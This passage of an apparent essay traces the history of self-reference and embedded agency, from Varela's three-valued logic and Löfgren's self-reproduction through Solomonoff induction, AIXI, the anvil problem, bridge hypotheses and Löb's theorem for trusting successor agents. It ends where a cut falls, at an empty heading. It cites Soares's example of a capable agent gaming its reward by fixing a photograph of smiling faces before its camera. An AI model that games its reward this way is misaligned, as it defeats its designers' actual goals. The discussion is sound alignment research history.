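In the logical interpretation, the mark means "true" and an empty space means "false". Putting an expression in brackets negates it, and writing two expressions side by side joins them with "or". The rules then mean that "true or true" is true and that "not true" is false.

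Re-entry occurs when an expression contains itself as a part, as in f = (f). In logic, this means f = not f, which neither truth value satisfies, as with the liar sentence. Not every re-entry is paradoxical, since f = ((f)), or f = not not f, holds for both values.

Spencer-Brown compared the paradoxical case with x² = −1, which can be rewritten as x = −1/x. Substituting 1 for x on the right-hand side gives −1, and substituting −1 gives 1. Mathematicians solved this equation by introducing a new number, i. In *A Calculus for Self-Reference*, Varela (1975) similarly introduced a third value, which he called the autonomous value, for an expression that indicates itself. Negating this value leaves it unchanged, so it solves the equation f = not f.

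Varela (1979), in *The Extended Calculus of Indications Interpreted as a Three-Valued Logic*, set out the rest of the logic. "Or" works as follows:

| p or q | q true | q false | q = A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p true** | true | true | true |
| **p false** | true | false | A |
| **p = A** | true | A | A |

"And" and "if" are defined using "not" and "or", with "if p then q" meaning "not p or q". Varela reported that the system is consistent and that its axioms are enough to derive every correct equation. He acknowledged that the tables are identical to those Kleene had published in 1938, where the third value stands for "undefined". Varela added a new interpretation of that value, an underlying calculus of indications and a way of reasoning by equations.

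Not every three-valued logic would have worked. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had devised one in which "if p then q" is true when p and q both have the third value. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then it is false." In Łukasiewicz's logic, it has no possible value:

- If it is true, it amounts to "if true, then false", which is false.
- If it is false, it amounts to "if false, then true", which is true.
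- If it has the third value, both halves have that value, so the whole sentence is true.

In Varela's logic, the sentence has the value A, because "if A then A" is also A. As Varela noted, Moh Shaw-Kwei had shown in 1954 that paradoxes come back in all logics of Łukasiewicz's kind, by an argument that doesn't apply to Kleene's. The drawback is that "if p then p" and "p or not p" are no longer true for every p.

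Kleene's tables make it possible to assign values consistently to any finite list of sentences that refer to one another. One can assign A to every sentence and recalculate repeatedly. Replacing an A among the inputs with "true" or "false" may change the output from A to "true" or "false", but never from "true" to "false" or the other way round. Once a sentence has become true or false, it therefore stays that way, so the process must stop at a consistent assignment. The philosopher Saul Kripke used Kleene's tables and fixed points in his theory of truth, published in 1975, the same year as Varela's calculus. Kripke's theory became a standard reference in philosophical logic.

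Varela acknowledged that the third value in his logic deals with self-reference only "in a very loose way". When he added an expression for "the value of p is v", his table made the report "p is autonomous" autonomous as well, even when the report was a separate sentence that did not refer to itself. He found this "highly unpalatable", but it would be hard to avoid. If reports about values were always true or false, the logic could describe its own values completely, and the paradox would return with the sentence "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is true, then it is not true. If it is false or autonomous, then it is not true, which is what it states, so it is true.

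Kauffman and Varela developed another interpretation in 1980, in which f = not f describes a process in time. If an electronic inverter feeds its output back to its input after a short delay, the output alternates between on and off. The equation is then f(t + 1) = not f(t), which is not contradictory because it never requires f to have two values at the same moment. This interpretation distinguishes an alternation that begins with "true" from one that begins with "false", while the single value A represents both. Joining the two alternations with "or" gives a result that is true at every moment, whereas "A or A" is only A.

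In 1979, Paul Cull and William Frank published a harsher criticism in the journal where Varela's calculus had appeared. They argued that Spencer-Brown's system is ordinary Boolean algebra in an obscure notation and does not solve the problem of self-reference. They were right about the algebra of true and false, but their criticism is less damaging to Varela's extension, which is consistent regardless of its notation and which Varela himself had compared with Kleene's work.

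### Self-reference by axiom and by construction

Varela postulated his third value. The Swedish systems theorist Lars Löfgren had done something similar for self-reproduction while on leave at the University of Illinois. His paper *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction* (1968) does not count von Neumann's automaton as completely self-reproducing, because the automaton depends on outside parts and rules. A completely self-reproducing thing would have to produce itself from itself alone. A function π that does this satisfies π(π) = π.

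In set theory, a function is a set of pairs, each of an argument and a value, so a function that is its own argument is inside one of its own pairs. Löfgren showed that this creates a loop of membership: the function π is a member of {π}, {π} is a member of {{π}}, and {{π}} is a member of π. The axiom of restriction, part of many versions of set theory, forbids such loops. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that no function can be its own argument, and the biologist Robert Rosen had found a paradox in the idea of a function that produces itself.

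Löfgren answered that the other axioms of set theory neither imply the axiom of restriction nor contradict it. Complete self-reproduction cannot be derived from those axioms, but it can be assumed without contradiction if they are consistent. His simplest example is a set whose only member is itself, x = {x}.

This refutes the claim of paradox, but the set x = {x} is a poor model of an organism because it has no parts to assemble and no instructions to follow. Löfgren wrote that the reproduction of cells presents no logical difficulty and follows easily from Kleene's recursion theorem. He thought that complete self-reproduction mattered mainly for theories of evolution. Glanville was less cautious and wrote that organisms made of cells clearly contain a complete and consistent description of themselves, but by Löfgren's standard they do not. For example, a bacterium's DNA includes instructions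 for ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, but these instructions have no effect unless the bacterium already has ribosomes from its parent.

Kauffman (2017), in *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, argued that there is no need to assume autonomy as an axiom, because one can construct it in a reflexive domain, a collection of objects in which each object is also an operation on the whole collection. It is not obvious that such a collection can exist, because any set with two or more members has more operations on it than members. A set with two members, for example, has four operations. Soto-Andrade, Jaramillo and colleagues (2011), in *Ouroboros avatars*, explain how the logician Dana Scott solved the problem around 1972 by counting only operations that are continuous in a suitable sense. He started with a small space, formed the space of continuous operations on it, and repeated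 this step on each result without end. The limit of this series matches its own space of continuous operations.

In a reflexive domain, every operation has a fixed point. Kauffman, in *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, made such fixed-point theorems the basis of his later treatment of eigenforms. The standard proof, from the theory of computable functions, is short:

1. Take any operation F in the domain.
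2. Define an operation G that applies its input to itself and then applies F. In symbols, G(x) = F(x(x)).
3. G is also an object in the domain, so it can be its own input. Replacing x with G gives G(G) = F(G(G)).
4. G(G) is therefore a fixed point of F.

G appears twice in G(G), as an operation and as its own input, like the stored string in a quine. Unlike "halve and add one", this construction doesn't need a starting value or convergence.

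Glanville once asked Kauffman whether every recursion has a fixed point. Not every function on numbers has one, since "add one" doesn't, but Kauffman replied that on von Foerster's model every recursion does. The endless expression F(F(F(…))) doesn't change when one more F is put around it, so it is a fixed point of F. But for "add one" this expression is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is not a number. Negation similarly has a fixed point in Scott's spaces, where a least element stands for having no information yet, because negating no information still gives no information. A program that answers a question by calling itself and reversing the result likewise runs forever without returning an answer. We can always get a fixed point by admitting new objects, but finding one this way may not resolve the question that led us to look for it.

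According to Soto-Andrade and colleagues, Varela and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen extended Spencer-Brown's calculus in 1978 with a construction modelled on Scott's.

### What a language can describe about itself

Löfgren's later work concerns the limits of self-description. *Towards system* (Löfgren, 1988) treats a language as a pair of processes, one that produces descriptions and one that interprets them. Löfgren maintained that no language can completely describe both of its own processes. A richer language can describe them, but it cannot completely describe its own. He called this limitation linguistic complementarity.

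For formal languages, the argument rests on a theorem that he calls the diagonalization theorem. In a language rich enough to express basic arithmetic, every property W that the language can express has a sentence φ for which the following is provable:

φ ↔ W(⌜φ⌝)

Here ⌜φ⌝ is a code number for φ. The sentence φ is therefore equivalent to the claim that φ has the property W, so φ is a fixed point of W. Löfgren's everyday example is "this sentence contains precisely fortyfive letters", which is true.

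The theorem allows a language to describe some properties of its own sentences but not others. If a language could express "is a true sentence of this language", it could also express "is not true", and the theorem would supply a sentence φ that is true exactly when it is not true. The logician Alfred Tarski used this argument in the 1930s to prove that no language covered by the theorem can define its own truth. Such a language can express "is provable". Taking W to be "is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence, which under suitable assumptions is neither provable nor refutable. Taking W to be "is provable" gives a sentence that states that it is provable, and Löb showed that it is.

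Löfgren (1990), in *On the partiality of self-reference*, concluded that every consistent form of self-reference is partial, and he applied this beyond formal languages. He had theorems for formal languages, but for genetic and natural languages he was generalizing from examples, as he acknowledged in 1988.

Löfgren comes closer to the later problem of embedded agency than von Foerster or Varela does. He observed that people have to distance themselves from nature to describe it objectively, although they also want to be part of it. He also explained Löb's theorem three decades before Demski and Garrabrant used it to show how an agent can go wrong when it reasons about its own actions. But Löfgren was interested in what a language can express about itself, and his argument doesn't include an agent choosing between actions.

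### Learning, predicting and choosing

Von Foerster thought the two calculi made it possible to deal with observing "rigorously". Decades later, Kauffman defended the approach by arguing that building mathematics out of distinctions shows how the observer is involved in the resulting models. They were right that self-reference need not lead to contradiction, and this removed one objection to a theory of the observer. Such a theory would also have to explain how an observer finds out that it is wrong.

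The neuroscientist Karl Pribram raised this problem with von Foerster at a symposium whose proceedings appeared in 1984. Pribram accepted the view that observers invent the order they find, but asked why events in his laboratory still surprised him, even when he knew how they were supposed to go. Von Foerster answered that Pribram was so inventive that he even invented his surprises. He then suggested that Pribram had been able to see something new because he had stopped looking for explanations. This may be good advice for a scientist, but it doesn't explain where the surprise comes from or how Pribram should change his expectations afterwards.

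The calculus of recursions does not solve this problem either, as the robot approaching the box shows. If its laser reads half a metre too long, the robot will still settle smoothly, but at 2.5 metres, only half a metre from the box. Its behaviour is stable even though its estimate is wrong. To discover the error, the robot would need a second source of information, such as a bumper or a count of wheel turns, and a rule for what to do when the two sources conflict. Such a rule is a theory of learning, which neither calculus includes.

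Löfgren did consider learning. He pointed out that someone who describes an object has usually observed only some of its properties and has to infer the others. He argued that a language can't completely describe this process of inference if the process is part of that language, because the process is too complex. He also remarked that Wiener and Turing had recognized the importance of learning but hadn't analysed it mathematically in this way. His result limits how completely induction can be described, but he doesn't propose a method of induction that works within that limit.

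Prediction is a better example of how fixed points can be useful, because an analyst who knows how a share price responds to forecasts can find a forecast that comes true. An eigenform can be just as useful when somebody specifies the operation F. In his Geneva talk, von Foerster specified operations only in examples unrelated to perception, such as halving a number or counting letters, and left the creature's own operation unspecified.

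Even those sympathetic to the project thought its mathematics had seen little use. Jorge Soto-Andrade worked on fixed points with Varela in the 1980s. In 2011, he and his colleagues wrote that nobody seemed to have made meaningful use of such formalisms to study self-reference in biology, the field for which Varela had built his calculus.

The third value, A, is least helpful when someone has to make a choice. The robot that always drives to the end it did not forecast can now forecast A without contradiction, but it will still arrive at one end or the other, and A doesn't help the engineer decide where to put the charging dock. A probability would be more useful. Suppose the robot forecasts the left end with probability p and then goes there with probability 1 − p. The forecast is correct when p = 1 − p, so p = ½, and the engineer can use that number to compare the two positions for the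 dock. Alignment researchers later used randomization in a similar way to define reflective oracles for agents that reason about one another.

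## 2000 to 2015: AIXI and the problem of induction from inside the world

Von Foerster's and Varela's calculi had no rule for learning, although Ray Solomonoff had published a very general one in 1964. His method predicts the next item in any sequence that a computer program could print. In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to it to define AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about an unknown world while acting in it. AIXI is not part of that world, and Hutter's definition is exact enough to show the problems this causes. By 2015, several researchers had tried to define agents that are part of the world they learn about.

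### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor receives one bit at a time and gives a probability that the next bit will be 1. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a chosen universal computer can run. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so every additional bit halves the weight. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, justifies this by counting. There are 2<sup>N</sup> explanations that are N bits long, so any particular long explanation should get less weight than a short one.

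Suppose that the robot's bumper sends 1 when it touches something and 0 otherwise, and that only three programs are available.

| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 3 bits | 4/32 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 4 bits | 2/32 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … | 5 bits | 1/32 |

If the bumper sends 0 twice, the predictor discards B. The remaining weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and only C has a 1 next, so the predictor assigns a 1 the probability 1/5. If a 1 arrives, only C is left.

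The full method guarantees a limit on the predictor's total surprise, where the surprise at each bit is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability the predictor gave to that bit. A bit given probability ½, for example, adds one unit. If some program of ℓ bits prints the sequence, the total never exceeds ℓ, however long the sequence is, because that program contributes at least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to the probability of the whole sequence. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* compares the programs to experts whom the predictor trusts according to their record. The predictor learns to follow a good expert before it has made many bad predictions by giving that expert too little weight.

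The same guarantee implies that no program can be Solomonoff's predictor. If one were, a programmer could write a second program that runs the predictor and always prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of ½ or less. The predictor's total surprise would grow by at least one unit with each bit and eventually exceed the length of the second program, which would contradict the guarantee. The robot that drives to the end of the wall it did not forecast defeats a prediction in the same way, but here the predictor and its adversary are separate programs.

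### AIXI's formula

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return percepts. With r<sub>t</sub> for the reward in the percept e<sub>t</sub> and m for the last step that counts, AIXI's choice at step k is

a<sub>k</sub> = argmax(a<sub>k</sub>) Σ(e<sub>k</sub>) … max(a<sub>m</sub>) Σ(e<sub>m</sub>) [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ(q) 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

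- Σ(q) 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> adds up the weights of all programs q that return exactly the percepts e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>m</sub> when given the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>. Programs that disagree with the past drop out here.
- [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] is the total reward from now until the last step.
- Each Σ(e) adds up the cases for what the agent might perceive, and each max(a) picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent sees one percept before it chooses its next action.
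- argmax(a<sub>k</sub>) returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose that the robot may press one of two buttons, twice in all, and that three programs are in play.

| Program | Left button | Right button | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | pays 1 | pays 0 | 3 bits | 4/32 |
| Generous | pays 1 | pays 3 | 4 bits | 2/32 |
| Trap | pays 1 | pays 0, and afterwards neither button ever pays | 5 bits | 1/32 |

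Pressing left twice earns 2 under every program, which is worth 2 × 7/32 = 14/32. Pressing left and then right is worth 13/32. If the robot presses right first and receives 3, it knows that Generous is correct and presses right again for a total of 6, which contributes 6 × 2/32 = 12/32. If it receives 0, it presses left next and earns 1 under Plain and nothing under Trap, which contributes 4/32. Pressing right first is therefore worth 16/32, so AIXI does it. Right is the worse button on the first press alone, with 6/32 against 7/32 for left, but AIXI presses it for the information, despite a one in seven chance that Trap is correct and the robot earns nothing afterwards.

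### Where AIXI stands

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input, and none of them describes the processor that computes those actions. Adding more programs cannot fix this, because no program can compute AIXI's choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the history of actions and percepts AIXI learns from comes from a process outside its set of hypotheses.

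Weakening the agent may not avoid the problem. Soares considers a predictor that uses only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. If there are a million such programs and t is 1,000, the predictor may need a billion steps per turn. A program that simulates the room, including the predictor, would then need at least a billion steps too, so the 1,000-step limit excludes it. Soares concludes that the predictor would assign zero probability to its own existence. The same difficulty arose for von Neumann's automaton when it had to contain its own plan. The weakened predictor may still do well, since a short program can often predict the laser's readings without simulating the robot, but it cannot consider the hypothesis that its own calculation is happening in the room.

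Soares gives an example in which the calculation matters. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize with the action P, or crack the box with the action X and take them all, but working out how to do X takes a very long computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Suppose two robots do X on the same turn. One has an efficient processor, so it stays cool and gets ten prizes. The other overheats and gets none. An AIXI environment receives only the actions, so it must give both robots the same result. A programmer could write a separate environment for each robot with its heat built in, but then the robots would no longer be compared on the same task.

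### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares, Demski and Garrabrant worked on these problems. According to the Alignment Forum entry *Anvil Problem*, he predicted that both AIXI and its computable approximation would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither can represent an outside event that changes its own computations.

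Suppose that AIXI runs in a cabinet, controls a robot arm, and is deciding whether to pull an anvil down onto the cabinet. In one program that models its environment, the camera picture turns black after the impact and every later reward is 0. In another, the camera shows a dented cabinet and the rewards continue. Both programs fit everything that has happened so far, so AIXI weighs them against each other only by their lengths. Even under the first program, the formula still picks the best action at every step after the impact, so it cannot represent the possibility that the anvil destroys AIXI and no more actions are chosen.

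This may do no harm, since expecting a black picture with no reward gives AIXI as good a reason to leave the anvil alone as expecting death would. In the discussion of Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), a reader objected that the anvil combines two problems, one of which is how to learn in an environment where some mistakes are irreversible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, already knew this problem, and the reader doubted that it has a general solution without prior knowledge or supervision. The button example supports the objection, since AIXI risks the Trap without any confusion about itself, just as a child who has never heard of anvils could be killed by one.

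The second problem, what AIXI can learn from other machines, remains. Suppose engineers crush a hundred identical cabinets in front of the camera, and each time the attached arm goes limp. A person in AIXI's place would conclude that her own arm will go limp if the anvil hits her cabinet. AIXI's programs can contain all the physics of cabinets and arms, but each has to specify where AIXI's actions enter the scene. A program in which they enter at the cabinet predicts that crushing it will cut them off, while one in which they enter at the arm predicts that the arm will keep responding. AIXI's experience so far fits both, because its own cabinet has never been damaged. Engineers could help by interfering with the cabinet harmlessly and letting AIXI see the effects. Some later variants of AIXI, including the one that Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025, treat the agent's actions as something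 to predict.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave another answer in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some of AIXI's programs stop returning percepts at some point, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. If the only two possible percepts have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. They interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die at that step, because an agent that gets no percept has nothing to respond to and takes no more actions. On this reading, some of AIXI's hypotheses include the end of its experience, so the claim that it cannot represent its own death at all is too strong.

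Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which maximizes expected reward treats missing probability exactly like a state in which every reward is 0 forever. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step and jumping off a cliff means certain death. The agent waits, because death counts as 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes waiting worth −0.5 per step, but death still counts as 0, so the agent jumps. In the usual theory, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change any decision. They tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device, by designing an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so.

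AIXI's estimate of the danger also falls as it survives. Suppose one environment gives the agent a one in ten chance of dying at every step, and a safe one otherwise returns the same percepts with the same relative frequencies. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. If the odds start even, they are about 1 to 194 after fifty steps, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero in this way, whatever the true chance is. An onlooker who saw the agent survive fifty steps would also become more confident that it was safe, so the update is not in itself a mistake. But the onlooker could have seen the agent die, which is evidence the agent can never receive. The estimate does not fall for a danger the agent never tries, because an agent that always stays away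 from a cliff gets no evidence that the cliff is harmless.

The reply gives AIXI a way to represent the end of its experience, but doesn't connect that end to the cabinet. AIXI still has to guess whether anvils or feathers stop the percepts, and it cannot confirm a correct guess about its own case and use it afterwards. Missing probability also represents only death. A blow that halves the processor's speed leaves the camera working, so no probability is missing. The agent's later choices will be worse, but the formula still assumes that each will be the best possible.

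### Orseau and Ring: the world computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring move the agent into the environment in two stages. The first stage moves only the agent's storage. At each time step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. The proposal may go through unchanged, or an engineer or an accident may alter it. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program.

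This step already rules out an agent that does at least as well as every rival in every environment. Because the environment can read the agent's code, for any agent there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1.

In the second step, the environment also runs the program. The agent becomes a stretch of bits in the world that changes by the same laws as everything else. If π<sub>t</sub> stands for those bits at step t, the value of a history is

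V(π<sub>1:t−1</sub>) = Σ(π<sub>t</sub>) ρ(π<sub>t</sub> | π<sub>1:t−1</sub>) [γ<sub>t</sub> u(π<sub>1:t</sub>) + V(π<sub>1:t</sub>)]

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier bits into π<sub>t</sub>, u scores the history so far, and γ<sub>t</sub> gives distant steps less weight. The best agent is the initial pattern π<sub>1</sub> with the highest value among all patterns up to a fixed length. The formula no longer contains actions or percepts.

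Their example is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. The designer may fill in a square of cells, which should include a pattern called the agent's "heart". The agent scores 1 for every step the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy it. A 20-by-20 square allows 2<sup>400</sup> possible agents, and the best is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. A good design might detect gliders and block them.

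Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton was already made of the same cells as the world around it. Orseau and Ring added a score and an uncertain environment, which turned his construction into a problem about agency.

They also faced von Foerster's difficulty with systems that have no skin. Once the grid starts running, the boundary between the agent and its environment may blur or vanish, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. They asked which part of the computation is the agent, but left the question open. The formula works without an answer because whoever writes u decides which cells to look at, much as Ashby's experimenter decides which variables to list.

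Orseau and Ring treat self-reference similarly. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions also changes the world by calculating, so it seems to need a theory of itself. Orseau and Ring avoid supplying one by comparing whole agents on how well they perform. The best agent may or may not reason about itself.

This describes the designer's problem well but leaves the agent's problem of learning unsolved. Soares objects that ρ has to contain our beliefs about the world before the search begins. Orseau and Ring recommend a mixture like Solomonoff's for ρ, adjusted by whatever people know, so the designer does the learning, still by Solomonoff-style induction. *Embedded World-Models* similarly criticizes the approach for relying on a superintelligent designer who considers reality from outside and then places an agent in it. Orseau and Ring note that the programmers are also part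 of the environment, but their formula doesn't describe how a programmer inside the world could carry out the search. Wyeth and Hutter worry that the model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Bridge hypotheses

Rob Bensinger developed ideas that Yudkowsky had posted on Facebook. His *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) introduced naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner as a physical part. Bensinger wrote that leading models of induction do not let reasoners treat their own computations as processes in the world. Such a learner needs, among other things, a bridge hypothesis, which is a rule that links states of the modelled world to the learner's experiences.

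His example is an imaginary agent named Cai, which receives four coloured patches at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai starts from the assumption that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and gray tiles, and that the patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. The northern patch is yellow, yellow, cyan and yellow in four successive readings. Bensinger compares two explanations:

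- Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black always looks cyan, white yellow and gray magenta. The northern tile therefore turned black for a moment, and the laws of the grid need several special cases to allow this.
- Hypothesis B has a simple law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades. The northern tile turned gray for a moment. The bridge is the same as in A, except that gray in the north looks cyan.

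Both hypotheses fit all the readings so far but give different predictions for later ones. The choice between them depends on how Cai weighs a complicated law against a complicated bridge. If A took 20 bits for its laws and 5 for its bridge, and B took 12 and 8, Solomonoff's weights would be 2<sup>−25</sup> and 2<sup>−20</sup>, and Cai should consider B 32 times as likely. But no one had worked out how to measure the lengths of laws and bridges on a common scale. Bensinger warned that if Cai could choose any bridge freely, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms correspond to its experiences in some elaborate way. If it insisted too strictly on simple bridges, he warned, it would conclude that the world consists of things shaped like its own sensations.

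A complete physical model includes the robot's sensors, such as its bumper, but the robot still needs the bridge. Suppose the robot has a correct model of every atom in the room, including its own, and the model gives the voltages on two wires in its circuits. The robot's data are ones and zeros, so it needs the bridge to relate those voltages to its data.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
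|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire 1 in the model | 5 volts | 0 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |
| Wire 2 in the model | 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts | 5 volts |
| The robot's data | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |

The next bit will be 1 if the data come from wire 1 and 5 volts counts as 1, but 0 if they come from wire 2 and 5 volts counts as 0. Both bridge hypotheses fit the first three steps and share the same physical model. Until the robot assigns a probability to each, it can't predict its next bit, even with a perfect model of the room. It could trace the wires in the model to see which one its program reads, but that also requires a bridge hypothesis about which processor in the model is its own.

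Bensinger argued against having the engineer tell the robot which wire to use, because designers are never completely certain how a machine's data arise from its hardware, and a fixed rule fails when the hardware changes. If somebody swaps the wires, the robot's predictions go wrong in a systematic way. A robot that can revise its bridge notices this, but one with a fixed bridge has to attribute the errors to the room.

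Bensinger was uneasy about bridge hypotheses too. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), he called them extremely awkward because they draw a permanent line between two kinds of belief in a world that has only one kind of stuff. He still defended them, arguing that an agent needs expectations to predict anything and data to learn, and that without a bridge between the two it would never use the data to change its mind. He allowed that updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all possible data in advance and never revises its beliefs, might not need them.

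### What a formal theory would require

The title of Soares's report describes it as formalizing two problems, but he could formalize them only for an agent outside the world. For Solomonoff's prediction problem, he specified the possible environments, how to score an agent's predictions in each, and how much weight to give each environment. He found that all three were open questions for an agent inside the world.

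The set of possible environments should contain only programs that embed the agent, since almost all programs don't, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to embed an algorithm. The set also has to include the real world, whose physics may surprise us. Scoring the agent is difficult because its actions can affect what it has to predict. It might build a better sensor, or it might make its surroundings duller and easier to predict, and it isn't clear whether either should raise its score. Simpler worlds should get more weight, but a measure of simplicity for "possible realities" may be harder to define than program length.

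The second problem concerns action. Hutter scores an agent by the rewards it perceives. Soares's counterexample is an agent that is rewarded when smiling faces appear in its video input. If it is very capable, it is likely to put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. The score should therefore depend on what happens in the world, which again requires a link to the agent's model. An agent meant to make diamond has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, even if the best model is written in terms of quantum fields rather than atoms. Soares called this ontology identification. It resembles the bridge problem, except that the designer's goals, rather than the agent's data, have to be linked to the model.

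### Von Foerster's question and the bridge

Von Foerster asked what properties an observer must have to make a description. A bridge hypothesis starts from a description of a world and specifies how that world produces the observer's data. Von Foerster and Bensinger both considered a description of the world incomplete until it includes the describer's connection to it. In support, von Foerster argued that an observer without properties could not describe anything, and Bensinger argued similarly that an agent without a bridge hypothesis could not learn anything.

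The later work treats the connection between the world and sensation as an explicit hypothesis, which can be wrong. In von Foerster's Geneva talk, a single rule S turned a creature's movement into its next sensation. A bridge hypothesis separates this rule into two parts, S(m) = b(w(m)), where w gives the state of the world after the movement m, and b gives the sensation which that state produces. The separation matters for the robot that stops too close to the box because its laser reads half a metre too long. With the box at 3 metres, the reading at position x is 3.5 − x. The reading would be the same if the laser were accurate and the box were at 3.5 metres. Von Foerster's rule S is the same in both cases, and so is the fixed point at 2.5 metres. Separating w and b makes these two hypotheses, each with its own weight. If the robot drives on and its bumper touches the box when its wheels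 have measured 3 metres, it can discard the hypothesis that the laser is accurate and correct for the error.

Solomonoff's method also partly answers von Foerster's question about an observer's properties. To predict, an observer needs a set of hypotheses, a weight for each, and a rule for changing the weights when data arrive. Von Foerster gave no such list, and Pribram's complaint that events in his laboratory still surprised him shows what was missing. In Solomonoff's method, a surprise is an observation that the observer considered improbable, and it shifts weight to the hypotheses under which it was more probable.

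Besides asking where an observer's data comes from, von Foerster wanted the person who writes a theory to account for having written it. The robot's bridge hypothesis does not account for the engineer's choice of the robot's hypotheses and weights. Demski and Garrabrant, who adopted the idea of a bridge in *Embedded World-Models*, raised a doubt that von Foerster would have recognised. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, they noted that each hypothesis still describes a world as if from nowhere and adds the observer afterwards. They found this a strange way for an agent inside the world to think, and doubted that babies learn like that.

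## 2013 to 2016: agents that reason about themselves

An agent that is part of the world can study its own program as it would any other object. It may try to work out whether its reasoning is reliable, what it is about to do, and what other agents expect of it. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at MIRI and their colleagues found that an agent that answers these questions by proof can fail badly. They also developed two theories, reflective oracles and logical induction, in which the agent answers with probabilities.

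### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory that can express basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". It would be natural to expect T to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this means only that whatever T proves is true. Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot. If T proves □P → P, then T proves P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" (□P → P) only if it already proves P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and if T proved this claim, it would also prove that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

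The proof uses the diagonalization theorem that Löfgren later discussed. Suppose T proves □P → P.

1. By the diagonalization theorem, there is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P). S amounts to "If T proves me, then P."
2. If T proves S, it proves □S → P. It can also check its proof of S, so it proves □S. Together these give a proof of P. T can follow this argument, so it proves □S → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □S → P.
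4. By step 1, □S → P is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can check that proof as well, so it proves □S, and with step 3 it proves P.

### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem in 2013 to agents that build their own successors. Suppose the robot may replace its program only if it can prove in T that the new program will never do anything unsafe. The new program likewise performs an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe.

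The old program can read the new program's code and establish that the new program will take only actions that T proves safe. It must still infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove that this inference holds only for actions it already proves safe. If T could prove this for every action, it would prove every action safe, including unsafe ones such as driving down the stairs.

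The old program could check each future action itself, but then it would gain little from having a successor. The robot cannot delegate the way a person can. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route to a new city but not each footstep, because she trusts her future self with the details.

A robot can delegate to a program that uses a weaker theory. If T<sub>1</sub> is T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true, a program that reasons in T<sub>1</sub> can approve one that reasons in T. It cannot approve another that reasons in T<sub>1</sub>, so each replacement has to use a weaker theory than the last. A robot that starts five such steps above T reaches T after five replacements.

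A program that trusts its successors without proof risks what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to return to its dock at some point. If each evening its program puts off docking because it reasons that tomorrow's program will either dock or leave the job to a later one that will, the robot never docks.

In LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent tiles itself when it creates similar agents, which then create more. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block trust between agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

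### The five-and-ten problem

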